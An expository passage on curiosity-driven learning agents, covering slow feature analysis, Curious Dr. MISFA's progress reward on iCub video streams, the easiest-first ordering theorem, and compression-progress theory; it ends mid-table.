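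Larger regions would reduce the noise but could hide small areas where the robot can learn. If such an area accounts for 5% of the visits to a region and its error falls by 0.50, the region's average falls by only 0.025. In 2009 Baranès and Oudeyer published a new version called R-IAC. According to *Robust Intrinsically Motivated Exploration and Active Learning*, it performs far better than IAC in a complex space where only a small part is learnable but not trivial. Oudeyer later described the division into regions as a search for the largest differences in learnability, whereas the original rule uses only the results of actions.

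IAC also depends on a short list of meaningful sensor values. With a raw camera image, the closest stored example might have similar lighting rather than the same toy. The 2007 paper leaves open how to combine IAC with richer representations, and how to compare progress between activities that use different representations.

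## Curious Dr. MISFA: learning representations from several video streams

Oudeyer and Kaplan's robots needed a short list of meaningful sensor values, which their designers supplied. A camera delivers thousands of pixel values, few of which mean anything alone. In 2012 Kompella, Luciw and colleagues at IDSIA, Schmidhuber's institute in Lugano, built an agent that learns its own short list and is rewarded for its progress in doing so. They presented it in *Autonomous Learning of Abstractions using Curiosity-Driven Modular Incremental Slow Feature Analysis* and shortened the name to Curious Dr. MISFA. The agent learns from several video streams, one at a time, and decides after each visit whether to stay with that stream or switch to another.

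### What a slow feature is

Suppose a camera films a robot swinging its arm until the hand knocks over a cup. The pixels around the arm change in every frame, while the cup changes once. If you had to describe the scene with one number, you would probably choose the state of the cup. Slow feature analysis (SFA), which Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski published in 2002, finds such numbers without needing labeled data. It assumes that a signal changes faster than its underlying causes.

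The method looks for a function g that turns each frame x(t) into an output y(t) = g(x(t)) with the smallest possible value of

Δ(y) = average of (rate of change of y)²

under three constraints:

- y has a mean of 0 over time;
- y has a variance of 1;
- each further output is uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

Without the first two constraints, the best solution would be a constant, which never changes and carries no information. The third stops the method from finding the same feature twice. The function also has to compute its output from a single frame, so it cannot make that output change slowly by averaging over time.

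In a 100-frame film where the cup falls halfway through, an output of −1 while the cup stands and +1 after it falls meets the first two constraints. This output changes once, by 2, so Δ is 2² / 99, or about 0.04. An output that followed the arm and flipped between −1 and +1 every ten frames would have a Δ of about 0.36, and pure noise with a variance of 1 would have a Δ of about 2. Of these three, SFA would choose the output that tracks the cup because its Δ is the lowest.

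The underlying cause may be hidden in a combination of inputs. Kompella, Luciw and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Incremental Slow Feature Analysis*, use a standard example with two inputs that both change quickly:

x₁ = sin(t) + cos²(11t) and x₂ = cos(11t)

Subtracting the square of x₂ from x₁ leaves sin(t), which goes through one cycle while x₂ goes through eleven. When both are scaled to a variance of 1, sin(t) has a Δ of 1 and x₂ has a Δ of 121. SFA usually finds only weighted sums of its inputs, so the program first adds the squares and product of x₁ and x₂ as extra inputs.

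It then solves the problem in two stages. The first, whitening, rescales the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. Without this step, a direction could look slow only because the inputs vary little along it. The second stage finds the direction in which the differences between successive whitened frames are smallest. That direction gives the weights of the slowest feature.

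### Learning from one frame at a time

Ordinary SFA needs all the data before it starts. It also builds a table of how each input varies with every other, and for an image of 75 × 100 pixels this table has about 28 million separate entries. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of inputs.

The incremental version, IncSFA, updates its features after each frame and then discards the frame. Its cost per update grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. For the slowest feature, with weights w, the update is

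w ← (1 − η)w − η(ż · w)ż

followed by rescaling w to length 1. Here ż is the change in the whitened input since the previous frame, and η is a learning rate. The term ż · w is the amount by which the feature's output has just changed, so the update takes weight away from whatever caused the change. Suppose there are two inputs with equal weights of 0.71, and the first input has just changed by 1 while the second stayed the same. With η at 0.1, the weights become about 0.66 and 0.75. Repeated updates move the weight towards the input that changes least. Further features have an extra term that pushes them away from those already found.

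IncSFA needs more data than the batch method, but it still worked on real video. Kompella and colleagues filmed an iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, knocking over two plastic cups with random arm movements. After IncSFA was trained on episodes drawn from 50 recordings, its two slowest features sorted the images into four groups: both cups standing, only the blue one down, only the brown one down, and both down. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, did not separate these groups because it responded much more to the arm.

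### Why one representation is not enough

IncSFA can keep adapting because its learning rate doesn't have to fall to zero. In one test, Kompella and colleagues swapped the two input lines after about 60 passes through the data, and the features gradually adjusted, but this overwrote the old weights. A robot that watches a cup for a while and then looks elsewhere would likewise lose what it learned about the cup. Kompella (2014), in *Slowness Learning for Curiosity-Driven Agents*, gives this as the reason for storing finished representations separately.

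Mixing the streams during training has a different drawback. If each visit lasts 100 frames, an output that only identifies the current stream changes at most once every 100 frames, which is probably slower than anything happening within a stream. The module's slowest feature would then encode which stream is being observed, which is information the agent already has.

A separate learner for each stream, like the experts in Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, would avoid both problems. But Luciw, Kompella and colleagues (2013) object in *An intrinsic value system for developing multiple invariant representations* that an agent in an open-ended world cannot know how many learners to set aside. Two streams may also have the same underlying cause, in which case two learners would do the same work. Curious Dr. MISFA therefore trains one module at a time and keeps a library of finished ones. The choice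 of stream matters more than it did for the earlier robots, because every visit to a second stream makes the unfinished module fit the first less well, whereas an expert in Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity keeps its examples while the robot is elsewhere.

### One visit, step by step

Each stream comes from a behaviour that the designers define in advance, such as moving the shoulder at random until the hand has hit an object. One run of the behaviour is an episode. After each episode the agent does the following:

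1. It runs the images through every module in its library. If one of them already represents the stream well, the agent does no training, receives no reward and goes straight to step 5.
2. Otherwise, it trains the unfinished module on the images.
3. It measures how predictable the module's outputs are and compares the error with an earlier measurement. The fall in error is the reward.
4. If the error is below a set threshold, it freezes the module, adds it to the library and starts a new one.
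5. It updates its estimates of what staying and switching will earn, then either stays for another episode or switches to another stream.

Step 1, called gating, keeps the agent from getting reward for relearning a stream it has already mastered. It also lets one module serve every stream with the same cause.

### Measuring progress without a target

A predictor can compare its output with what happens next, but SFA has no correct answer to compare with. The module therefore has a second part that learns what outputs to expect. This part divides a variable already available to the robot, such as its shoulder angle, into bins and stores a few typical outputs, or cluster centres, for each bin. In Kompella's example, the finished feature outputs about −1.5 while the cup stands and 0.5 after it has fallen. Most shoulder angles then need two centres, one for each state of the cup. Angles where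 the hand has already passed the cup's position need only one, because the cup must have fallen.

The error in a bin is the distance between the module's output and the nearest centre, and the stream's error is the sum over all the bins. If 20 bins each have an error of 0.5, the total is 10. If an episode reduces the error in ten of them to 0.3, the total falls to 8 and the agent receives a reward of 2. A bin keeps its old error until the arm next reaches the bin's angle, so the total combines new measurements with older ones.

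Early in training the features change rapidly, so the cluster centres have to move with them. The clustering method moves the nearest centre towards each new output, merges the two closest centres, and starts a new centre at the latest output. Centres that have matched many outputs carry more weight and move less.

This reward measures how predictable the module's outputs have become, not whether they are useful. The variance constraint rules out a constant output, which would be the easiest way to make the outputs predictable. But a feature that identifies the stream can be just as predictable as one that tracks the cup, and the agent gets the same reward for learning either.

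The reward also included some false progress of the kind Oudeyer and Kaplan had warned about. In the 2012 experiments, the error jumped when the agent switched streams and dropped when it switched back. Both changes counted towards the reward, though they largely cancelled out over a round trip. Kompella and colleagues even saw a benefit in the occasional random detour, because it kept the reward for the original stream from fading before the module was finished. In the 2013 synthetic experiment, the agent compared each stream's error with the last error measured on the same stream. Even then, a detour can damage the unfinished module and leave the agent with something to relearn.

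### Staying and switching

When the agent switches streams, it cannot choose the next one, which is selected at random from the others with equal probability. Kompella and colleagues designed it this way because an agent that controlled the order could create patterns that none of the streams contains. For instance, alternating between the cup and ball streams would produce a regular signal, and the number of such combinations grows very quickly with the number of streams.

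Random switching is slow. With five streams, an agent needs four switches on average to reach a particular one, and each stop at another unlearned stream trains the module on the wrong data. For mazes, where each room has its own stream, Kompella later added a second policy that moves the agent directly towards the chosen room.

The agent keeps a moving average of its reward for each combination of current stream, decision and next stream. It also knows the probabilities of each move, so it can calculate the discounted value of staying and of switching. It does this with least-squares policy iteration, a reinforcement learning method that repeatedly evaluates the current policy and improves it. The agent can therefore accept some poor episodes on the way to a better stream, as the 1991 agent could. Because the rewards shrink as the module learns, the policy has to change faster than the module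 does.

At first the reward estimates are poor, so the agent makes many decisions at random. In the 2013 experiments the random share began at 60% and shrank by a constant factor after every episode. In the synthetic test that factor was 0.995, which takes about 500 episodes to bring the share below 5%. The agent resets the share whenever it starts a new module. If the share shrinks too quickly, the agent may settle on a stream before comparing it properly with the others, but every random switch interrupts the module's training.

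### Five streams, one of them unlearnable

The first tests used pairs of oscillating signals. With two regular streams and one of random noise, the agent learned both regular ones before it turned to the noise, where its module learned little beyond the average. With one regular stream among three noisy ones, it found the regular one. While it watched noise, its early rewards for staying and switching were similar, so it kept moving between streams until it reached one it could learn.

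Luciw and colleagues made the problem harder by hiding the signals in images. They used four sources, each a pair of numbers that changed over 1,000 time steps. IncSFA could learn three of them, but the fourth changed too irregularly. A random matrix turned each pair of numbers into a 20 × 20 pixel image. The agent chose among five streams, two of which came from the easiest source. Each episode showed 100 frames, and when the agent returned to a stream, the stream resumed where it had stopped.

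The table gives the main settings for this experiment and for the robot experiment in the same paper.

| Setting | Synthetic images | iCub video |
|---|---|---|
| Streams | 5 | 2 |
| Image size | 20 × 20 pixels | 75 × 100 pixels |
| Frames per episode | 100 | 50 to 250 |
| Bins for the cluster centres | 1,000 time steps | 20 shoulder angles |
| Centres per bin | up to 2 | up to 3 |
| Error below which a module freezes | 0.3 | 2.3 |
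| Factor reducing random decisions | 0.995 | 0.93 |
| Runs | 25 | 15 |

The two thresholds are on different scales. The synthetic experiment used an average error, while the robot's error was apparently a total over the 20 bins, so its threshold of 2.3 would be about 0.12 per bin.

In all 25 runs, the agent went through the same cycle. It moved among the streams while the features were changing too fast for the error to fall, settled on one stream until it finished a module for it, and then started to explore again. Every run produced modules for all three learnable sources, usually in order of difficulty. When the agent finished the module for the source that two streams shared, its expected reward fell for both streams. It never finished a module for the unlearnable stream because the error there stayed above the threshold.

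The agent received a penalty of 100, rather than no reward, on a stream it already knew. Luciw and colleagues say they used the penalty to speed up the experiment and that each run would only take longer without it. The penalty makes the agent leave a known stream quickly, but it also makes switching riskier. Once the agent has learned the shared source, two of the five streams carry the penalty. A switch from any of the other three has an even chance of landing on one of those two, for an average penalty of 50. When only one learnable stream is left, a switch away from the unlearnable stream has a three in four chance of a penalty. An agent that expects little reward from the last learnable stream could then do better by staying on the unlearnable one.

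This did not stop any of the 25 runs from finishing, probably because the agent still made some decisions at random. But it may partly explain why, in the typical run that the paper plots, the expected reward for the unlearnable stream rose after those for the learnable streams. By then, every switch from the unlearnable stream led to a penalty, so staying there was the best option left.

The paper claims that the intrinsic reward is essential, and that an agent exploring at random could not learn any meaningful representation. This is plausible, because an agent that kept switching would never stay with one stream long enough for its module to learn it. However, the experiments include neither a random agent nor one rewarded for error. A more demanding comparison would be an agent that stays with each stream for a fixed number of episodes, moving on early if it finishes a module. It would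 waste time on the unlearnable stream, but it might well learn the other three. Without such a comparison, the experiment shows that the progress reward can keep the agent with one stream long enough to learn, but not how much better it is than a fixed time limit.

### A cup that topples and an object that rolls

In the robot experiment, the iCub held out its hand and moved its shoulder at random until it hit the one object in view. In one stream the object was a cup, which always toppled in much the same way, and in the other it was an object that could roll in different directions. The researchers collected about 70 episodes for each. The robot received only greyscale images and its shoulder angle, with no object detector or description of its own arm. The first stage of IncSFA reduced the 7,500 pixels to between 10 and 15 numbers.

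Each finished module indicated whether its object was still in place or had been displaced, regardless of the arm's position. This was expected, because the background never changed, the arm changed constantly and the object changed once. Luciw and colleagues suggest that the output would also stay the same if a stick replaced the arm, though they did not test this.

To get this result, the researchers had to keep the robot's head still, because a moving camera might have led the features to track the head's position instead. They also had to start every episode with the object in the same place.

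They also had to change the rules for switching. The two streams looked so different that the slowest feature in the combined video was which stream the robot was watching. Switching between two streams is also not random, because there is only one other stream to go to. An agent that switched after every episode would give its module a regular alternation to learn. The module could make progress at telling the streams apart, and the agent would be rewarded for that progress while learning nothing about either object.

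The researchers solved this by giving the agent two episodes whenever it chose to stay and only one when it chose to switch. Suppose alternating reduces the error by 0.3 per episode and staying reduces it by 0.2. With one episode per decision, switching gives the larger reward. With two episodes for staying, staying gives about 0.4 per decision, compared with 0.3 for switching. While the agent stays, its module receives only one stream. An output that identifies the stream is then constant, which violates the variance constraint, so the module has to learn a different output. The rule would fail if alternating reduced the error by more than twice as much per episode as staying.

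Kompella calls the rule a "simple hack" and analyses what happens without it. If the mixture is easier to learn than either stream, the agent learns to switch every time and stores a representation of the mixture. It then learns the two streams separately, ending up with three modules instead of two. The agent loses time but still learns about the objects eventually.

Kompella also argues that the rule is unnecessary with more than two streams, because switching is then random. This is only partly convincing, because each stream still stays on for a whole episode. Random switching makes the order unpredictable, but the identity of the current stream still changes slowly, however many streams there are. Luciw and colleagues attribute the problem to the large visual difference between the two sets of images, which could also cause it with more than two streams. They did not see the problem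 with the five synthetic streams, whose images all looked like random patterns.

### From representations to skills

A module can detect a toppled cup without giving the robot a way to topple one. In his thesis, Kompella extended the system to learn actions too, under the name continual curiosity-driven skill acquisition. The iCub started with a single behaviour, a random walk of its right hand over a 10 × 5 grid of positions above a table, during which it could also open or close the hand. A plastic cup stood within reach, and a person put it back whenever the robot knocked it over.

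Curious Dr. MISFA first learned a feature for whether the cup had fallen. The program turned this feature into two states and combined them with the 50 hand positions, so the robot now distinguished 100 situations. It then learned a policy with a new reward, the size of the change in the feature's output from one step to the next:

r(t) = |y(t) − y(t − 1)|

This rewards the robot for changing the world rather than for learning about it, so it is not a learning-progress reward. It works because a slow feature rarely changes, so the few actions that do change it are likely to matter. The resulting policy moved the hand to where it would topple the cup. The robot also learned part of the experimenter's routine. After toppling the cup, it moved its hand to the right, because the experimenter happened to replace the cup only when the hand was far over on that side.

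The program then added two behaviours based on the skill. In one, the robot toppled the cup first and explored afterwards. In the other, it explored from the start but gave priority to the situations and actions that had been valuable for toppling. Each behaviour produced a new video stream, so the robot had three to choose from. The gating step removed the reward for streams that showed only more toppling.

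With the second new behaviour, the robot eventually closed its hand around the cup. The module for toppling could not account for the images that followed, and its error rose. The system's exploratory behaviours reward surprise, meaning actions that lead to high error in the modules already learned, so the robot repeated the grasp. It succeeded in 77 of 91 attempts, with most of the failures near the beginning. The progress reward then kept the agent on this stream until it had a module for grasping, from which it learned a grasping skill. Rewarding error was useful here because the surprising event was also learnable. As a safeguard against noise, the robot went back to a random walk if the error rose above a threshold.

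In a final test, the robot received an external reward for picking up the cup and putting it down at one of five positions. Kompella estimates that random movement had a 1 in 300 chance of picking up the cup and a 1 in 60 chance of then dropping it in the right place, or about 1 in 18,000 for both. With the grasping skill, picking up the cup largely stopped depending on chance. The behaviour that used this skill first and explored afterwards now worked, while the other tended to drop the cup close to where it had picked it up. Kompella describes a single run of learning, from toppling to grasping to placing, and gives no success rate over repeated runs. He adds that the robot might have learned to push the cup instead if the person had not been replacing it.

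### Streams chosen by hand

Luciw and colleagues count it as a drawback of their system that a designer must define the streams. Curious Dr. MISFA starts with its experiences already divided, whereas Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity had to divide them itself. In the iCub experiment, the designers had already separated the cup from the rolling object, arranged for the robot's hand to reach each one, and left out any stream that was pure noise. The agent only had to decide how long to watch each of two learnable streams.

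The skill-learning version reduces this dependence. It starts with one behaviour and adds two for each skill, so the robot had three after toppling and five after grasping. But the added behaviours all derive from the first, which the designers had limited to a flat grid above a table. Kompella used a precomputed map of postures to reduce the 41 joints of the robot's upper body to two coordinates for the hand. The program also builds each skill on a single stream, so skills form chains, and a new skill cannot combine several earlier ones at the same level.

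The features are weighted sums of pixels and do not carry over when an object moves to another part of the image. The grasping skill therefore applied only to that cup in that position. Kompella expects that the robot would have learned a more general feature if a person had put the cup back in different places, but he did not test this. He also proposes layered versions of SFA as a remedy.

Comparing how much two such agents have learned is also hard. Kompella points out that counting their modules or skills is not enough, because a crude learner might need many skills to match a single skill of a better one. He proposes testing curious agents on external tasks that the designers keep hidden from the agents. In the experiments with Curious Dr. MISFA, the designers knew which regularities the streams contained and could check whether the agent had found them, but they had no comparable way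 to check whether different streams would have taught the robot more.

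## Why the easiest stream is chosen first, and when that is the best order

Curious Dr. MISFA usually learned its streams from easiest to hardest. A stream is easy if the agent's current learner, with its current settings, needs few updates to represent it. The order could be different with another learner, or with IncSFA given extra inputs such as squares and products.

The agent prefers easy streams because its reward is the fall in error over an episode. If two streams start with the same error, the one whose error falls faster gives more reward at first. To test whether the agent chooses the easiest stream, we need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the rewards. Luciw and colleagues derived one from the learning rule and called it Ω (omega).

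### From two eigenvalues to a half-life

The derivation starts from IncSFA's update for its slowest feature, w ← (1 − η)w − η(ż · w)ż, followed by rescaling to length 1. To see where repeated updates lead, Luciw and colleagues replace the individual frames with their average effect. For any stream there is a set of directions, called eigenvectors, along which the average update shrinks the weights without turning them. Each direction has an eigenvalue λ, the average squared rate of change of the whitened input along it, so slow directions have small eigenvalues. One average update multiplies the part of w along a direction by

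1 − η − ηλ

Every part shrinks, but the part along the slowest direction shrinks least. Since the rescaling restores the total length, the slowest direction gradually takes over. The last competitor to disappear is the second-slowest direction. If λ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue and λ₂ the next smallest, each update multiplies the ratio of the second-slowest part to the slowest part by

Ω = (1 − η − ηλ₂) / (1 − η − ηλ₁) = 1 − η(λ₂ − λ₁) / (1 − η − ηλ₁)

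This number lies between 0 and 1, and a value close to 1 means slow learning. The ratio halves after k updates if Ωᵏ = 1/2, which gives

half-life = ln 2 / ln(1/Ω)

Under this formula, a stream's difficulty depends mainly on the gap between its slowest signal and the next slowest. In the earlier film of a robot arm and a cup, the output that tracked the cup had a Δ of 0.04 and the one that followed the arm had a Δ of 0.36. If these are the two smallest eigenvalues and η is 0.05, Ω is about 0.983 and the half-life is 41 updates. If the arm moves more slowly, so that its Δ is only 0.08, and the cup behaves exactly as before, the half-life rises to about 328 updates because the two signals are harder to tell apart.

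Kompella's three streams show the same thing. Their hidden signals went through four, three and two cycles, and the stream with the fastest hidden signal was the easiest to learn. Its half-life was about 68 updates, compared with 178 and 912 for the others. This is probably because its distracting signal was also much faster, at 44 cycles compared with 27 and 12.

Luciw and colleagues report Ω for the three learnable sources in the 2013 synthetic experiment, and roughly how many epochs each took to learn. They don't define an epoch, but each source lasted 1,000 time steps, so the last column assumes 1,000 updates per epoch.

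| Source | Ω | Half-life (updates) | Reported learning time (epochs) | Learning time in half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-A | 0.9933 | 103 | 2 to 3 | 19 to 29 |
| S-B | 0.9988 | 577 | 15 | 26 |
| S-C | 0.9997 | 2,310 | 40 | 17 |

The three values of Ω differ by less than 1%, but the half-life grows 22-fold from S-A to S-C. The reported learning time grows 13- to 20-fold, which is reasonably close. Rounding could explain some of the mismatch, since an Ω printed as 0.9997 could correspond to any half-life from about 1,980 to 2,770 updates.

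But seventeen half-lives would reduce the unwanted part of the weights more than 100,000-fold, far more than should be necessary, so some of the learning time was probably spent on things the formula leaves out. The formula describes the average update and omits the variation from frame to frame. It also ignores the whitening stage, which the derivation assumes progresses at about the same rate for every signal, and the cluster centres, which can settle only after the features do.

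### The order in the 2013 runs

The agent never calculates Ω. The researchers worked it out from the data, then checked whether an agent guided only by its rewards would follow the same order.

In the synthetic experiment, the agent finished a module for S-A first in all 25 runs. It learned S-B second in 18 runs, and in the other seven it learned S-C second and S-B third. (In the paper's text, S-A is mostly third, which is a slip for S-C.) In the iCub experiment, the stream with the toppling cup had an Ω of 0.9982 (a half-life of about 385 updates), and the one with the rolling object had an Ω of 0.9988 (about 577 updates). The robot learned the cup stream first in 14 of 15 runs.

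The result for S-A is less clear-cut than 25 successes in 25 runs would normally be, because two of the five streams shared S-A as their source. An agent that picked a learnable stream at random would have started with S-A half the time, and the unfinished module could train on either S-A stream. Still, an even chance would almost never produce 25 successes in a row. The result for S-B is weaker, since an agent choosing between S-B and S-C by coin toss would have about a 2% chance of getting 18 or more of the 25 runs right.

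Surprisingly, the agent was less reliable with S-B and S-C, whose half-lives differ fourfold, than with the two iCub streams, whose half-lives differ by half. The penalty of 100 for visiting a known stream may explain this. When the agent chose its first module, it had no known streams, so it faced no penalties, and it picked the easiest stream in 39 of 40 runs across the two experiments. When it later chose between S-B and S-C, leaving S-C to look for S-B risked a penalty much larger than anything it could gain from faster learning.

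Kompella's three-stream test, in which a known stream earned no reward rather than a penalty, is consistent with this explanation. The easiest stream came first in all 20 trials, and he reports that the others also followed in order of difficulty. However, the test also differed in having no unlearnable stream and a somewhat different reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

### A theorem about the order

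Kompella and colleagues published a theorem in 2016 that gives conditions under which the agent learns its streams from easiest to hardest. The argument, set out in Kompella's thesis, starts by defining the goal as ensuring that, at any time, the streams the agent has finished are the easiest ones available. Easiest-first is therefore optimal by definition, and the theorem does not prove that this order is best for any further purpose.

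The definition is reasonable if every module is equally valuable and the agent might have to stop at any time. Suppose the three synthetic sources take 2.5, 15 and 40 epochs to learn. An agent that learns the easiest first finishes its modules after 2.5, 17.5 and 57.5 epochs, while one that learns the hardest first finishes them after 40, 55 and 57.5. At every point, the easiest-first agent has finished at least as many modules as the other.

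To follow this order, the agent should stay on the easiest stream that it has not yet learned and switch away from all the others. Kompella proves that the agent finds this policy if it makes all its decisions at random for long enough. If it then follows the policy without random decisions, its unfinished module converges to the slow features of the chosen stream. In practice, the program can't detect when the policy has settled, so it gradually reduces the share of random decisions, a heuristic that the proof does not cover.

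The theorem requires the following conditions:

- There are at least three streams.
- The learning rate η is no more than 0.5, and η times the largest eigenvalue of any stream is below 0.5.
- Each new module starts with weights of length 1 that are not at right angles to the feature it should learn.
- The window over which the agent averages its progress is shorter than the shortest half-life, and the threshold for finishing a module is low enough that a new module doesn't already count as finished.
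- The streams' half-lives are far enough apart.

With n streams and a discount factor γ, the last condition requires, for every pair of streams of unequal difficulty,

half-life of the easier stream / half-life of the harder one < γ / (n − 1 − γ(n − 2))

The fraction on the right reflects the cost of looking for the better stream. Suppose that being on the easiest stream is worth V, and that switching earns nothing in itself. Each switch has a 1 in n − 1 chance of reaching that stream, and otherwise the agent must switch again. The value S of switching until it gets there satisfies

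S = γ[V + (n − 2)S] / (n − 1)

The solution is V times the fraction. If rewards are inversely proportional to half-lives, the condition therefore means that the agent does better by leaving the harder stream than by staying.

With five streams and γ at 0.99, the harder stream's half-life has to be at least about 4% longer than the easier one's before switching to the easier one is worthwhile. With 100 streams, it has to be twice as long, because the agent would need 99 switches on average to find the stream it wants. When two streams are too close, the agent may learn to stay on whichever one it happens to be on. This usually does little harm because the streams are similar in difficulty. Such closeness can't explain the seven runs in which S-C came before S-B, unless the agent discounted the future much more heavily, because S-C's half-life is four times as long.

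The conditions guarantee the order but may be stricter than necessary. In the three-stream test, Kompella averaged progress over 100 observations, even though the easiest stream had a half-life of only about 68 updates. This breaks his stated condition on the averaging window, but the agent still learned the streams in the predicted order.

### The strategic student

In 2012, Manuel Lopes and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer addressed whether easiest-first is also the best way to use limited time. They used the example of a strategic student who has several topics to study before an exam and wants the highest average mark. Luciw and colleagues cite them for the result that a learner should concentrate on the easiest topic it has not yet learned. This result depends on the kind of topics. Lopes and Montesano write in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) that choosing the topic with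 the steepest learning curve is close to optimal if the problem is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns.

If the topics are also independent, meaning that studying one doesn't change what the student can gain from another, the greedy choice is exactly optimal. Suppose four successive hours on history would add 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 marks, and four hours on chemistry would add 3, 2.5, 1 and 0.5. A student with four hours to spend can't do better than the four largest gains, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2, which total 11.5. Because each list runs from largest to smallest, a student who always takes the largest gain available collects these four.

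This student moves back and forth between history and chemistry, as would curious curve-followers with a separate learner for each stream. Suppose that each synthetic source starts with an error of 1, and that the error falls in proportion to the unwanted part of the weights. In episodes of 100 updates, S-A gives rewards of about 0.49, 0.25 and 0.13, and its fourth would be 0.07. The first episode of S-B would give 0.11, so a greedy agent would switch to S-B after three episodes, before it had finished with S-A. Curious Dr. MISFA has a reason to stay with S-A, because it has only one unfinished module, and training on S-B would undo some of what that module has learned about S-A.

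Greedy choice is less reliable when topics overlap. Suppose a student has time for two of three lessons. The first teaches skills 1 to 3, the second teaches skills 4 to 6, and the third teaches skills 2 to 5. A student who starts with the lesson that teaches the most will pick the third, then gain only one more skill from either of the others, for a total of five. The first two lessons together teach all six. *Making Evidence Actionable in Adaptive Learning* (2025), which deals with choosing learning materials for students, cites a standard guarantee that limits this kind of loss. When returns diminish and there is a single budget, a greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result.

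The same framework can describe choices other than which topic to study. Lopes and Montesano use it to choose among regions of a space, teachers, exploration strategies and representations. The student usually doesn't know the learning curves in advance, so Lopes and Oudeyer also proposed a bandit algorithm that estimates progress as it goes.

### A stream with a slow start

Greedy choice can fail badly when a stream yields nothing until the agent has studied it for some time. Suppose an agent has ten steps to divide between two streams. Stream A yields 1 point per step for five steps and then nothing. Stream B yields nothing for four steps and then 3 points per step for the next four.

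A greedy agent spends its first five steps on A and earns 5 points. Now neither stream offers an immediate gain. If the agent spends its five remaining steps on B, the first four earn nothing and the last earns 3 points, for a total of 8. The best plan is to spend eight steps on B first, for 12 points, and then two on A, for 2 more, which gives a total of 14.

The greedy agent needs some luck even to score 8 points. If it chose at random between streams whenever they offered equal gains, it would have only a 1 in 16 chance of spending the next four steps on B, which it must do to reach B's first reward in time. Otherwise, it would finish with 5 points.

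The loss also depends on the deadline. With five steps or fewer, the agent should just study A. With thirteen, it can collect all 17 points in either order. With six to twelve steps, starting with the easier stream uses up time the agent needs to get past B's slow start.

An agent that plans ahead could choose B if it knew B's learning curve, but that curve is hard to discover beforehand. Q-learning discovers that a dull state leads to a rewarding one by passing through both many times, whereas an agent can learn a stream for the first time only once. If it gives up on B after three steps, nothing in its experience of B indicates that it was close to making progress. If it persists and succeeds, it learns the curve too late to help with that choice and could use it only to judge other streams that resemble B.

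Curious Dr. MISFA has a mild version of this problem on every stream, because a new module's features at first change too fast for the error to fall. The agent gets past this partly because it makes many of its early decisions at random. If the error on a stream began to fall only after those early decisions, the agent might never learn that stream.

### When one stream prepares for another

The strategic student's greedy rule also assumes that learning one topic never makes another more productive to study, but in many subjects it does. Lopes and Montesano give the example of a robot that has to collect geological samples and report its results, which is easier if it has already mapped the area.

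Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot has six steps. Sampling gives 2 points per step without a map and 5 with one. Drawing the map takes two steps and gives 1 point for each. A greedy robot never draws the map, because sampling always gives more points per step, and it ends with 12 points. A robot that draws the map first ends with 22, of which 2 come from the map and 20 from its samples. The greedy robot does worse because it counts only the points mapping gives directly and ignores how the map improves later sampling. This happens even though neither sampling nor mapping has a slow start.

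Progress rewards work better when the preparatory stream is itself rewarding. An agent that follows progress will leave algebra alone if it can't yet multiply, because it will make little progress there. If it makes good progress with multiplication, it will learn that first. It can then discover that algebra has become learnable, provided that it occasionally goes back to check. The agent therefore learns the two subjects in the right order without knowing anything about prerequisites. This fails if the necessary preparation yields little progress, or if some unrelated stream always yields slightly more.

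An easy-to-hard order is therefore not evidence that the early lessons helped with the later ones. Luciw and colleagues similarly distinguish developmental stages, in which some abilities reliably appear before others, from continual learning, in which the earlier abilities are needed for the later ones. Their synthetic experiment shows only stages, because each new module started from scratch and finishing S-A did not make S-B easier.

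### Does past progress predict future progress?

When an agent returns to a stream because it recently learned something there, it assumes that the progress will continue. For IncSFA, this assumption is usually right. If the error shrinks by a constant proportion, each reward is a fixed fraction of the one before, so a large reward is followed by a fairly large one. But in other cases, an agent may make no progress for a long time and then suddenly find a pattern that explains much of its data.

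Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask how well past progress can predict such discoveries. They measure progress by how much shorter a description of the data becomes. The shortest possible description of a string of bits is the shortest computer program that outputs it, and that program's length is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Some short programs take a very long time to run, so an observer who allows more computing time may find a shorter description. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call each such improvement a drop.

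Their proofs use a related curve, which shows how well models of increasing complexity describe the data. A model is a set of possible strings that includes the actual one. Adding one bit to the model can always halve this set by storing one more bit of the data, but this doesn't shorten the total description. A drop happens when a more complex model captures a real pattern and the total description gets shorter.

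Suppose that an observer has examined all models of up to t bits, and that the last drop came at m bits. The difference t − m is the stagnation length. For two of the three assumptions about data that Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider, the probability of any further drop is roughly

2^−(t − m)

Ten bits of stagnation would reduce the chance to about one in a thousand, and twenty bits to one in a million. But the formula can be off by a factor that grows as a power of the data's length. For a string of a million bits, a factor equal to the length would cancel the reduction from twenty bits of stagnation. The result is therefore informative only when stagnation is much longer than the logarithm of the data's length.

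How much progress to expect depends on what data the agent is likely to meet. The length prior treats data as randomly typed bits, and the algorithmic prior treats it as the output of a randomly typed program, which makes patterns more common. Suppose the shortest description so far is 100 bits longer than the most complex model examined. If there is a further drop in description length, it saves about 2 bits on average under the length prior and about 50 under the algorithmic prior. A further drop is also about 99 times as likely under the algorithmic prior, so the expected saving is nearly 2,500 times as large. A third prior, the speed prior, also makes data less likely if it takes long to compute. Under this prior the chance of a further drop is close to zero, because the agent would probably have found any shorter description already.

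The results support curious agents' practice of leaving a stream that has stopped yielding progress, but give much less support to choosing the stream with the largest recent gain. In the theory, the size and number of past drops hardly matter compared with how recent the last one was. If two streams have both just produced a discovery, the size of the discoveries is no reason to prefer either stream. Herrmann and Schmidhuber contrast this with practical methods that rely mainly on the size of the latest progress.

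Streams with slow starts, like B, do exist, because for every possible pattern of drops there are strings that follow it closely. But they are rare under these priors, so giving up after long stagnation is usually right. This result is of little help in settings where slow starts are common. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that the priors miss something about structured data such as weather or living things, where each discovery may lead to further questions. For such data, they expect a long history of progress to be a better guide than the latest drop alone.

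Converting the theory's model complexities into computing times involves the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any program can calculate. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore tested the idea on three simple systems that can, in principle, carry out any computation. They ran every program up to a chosen length, for at most 100,000 steps each:

| System | What it does | Programs run |
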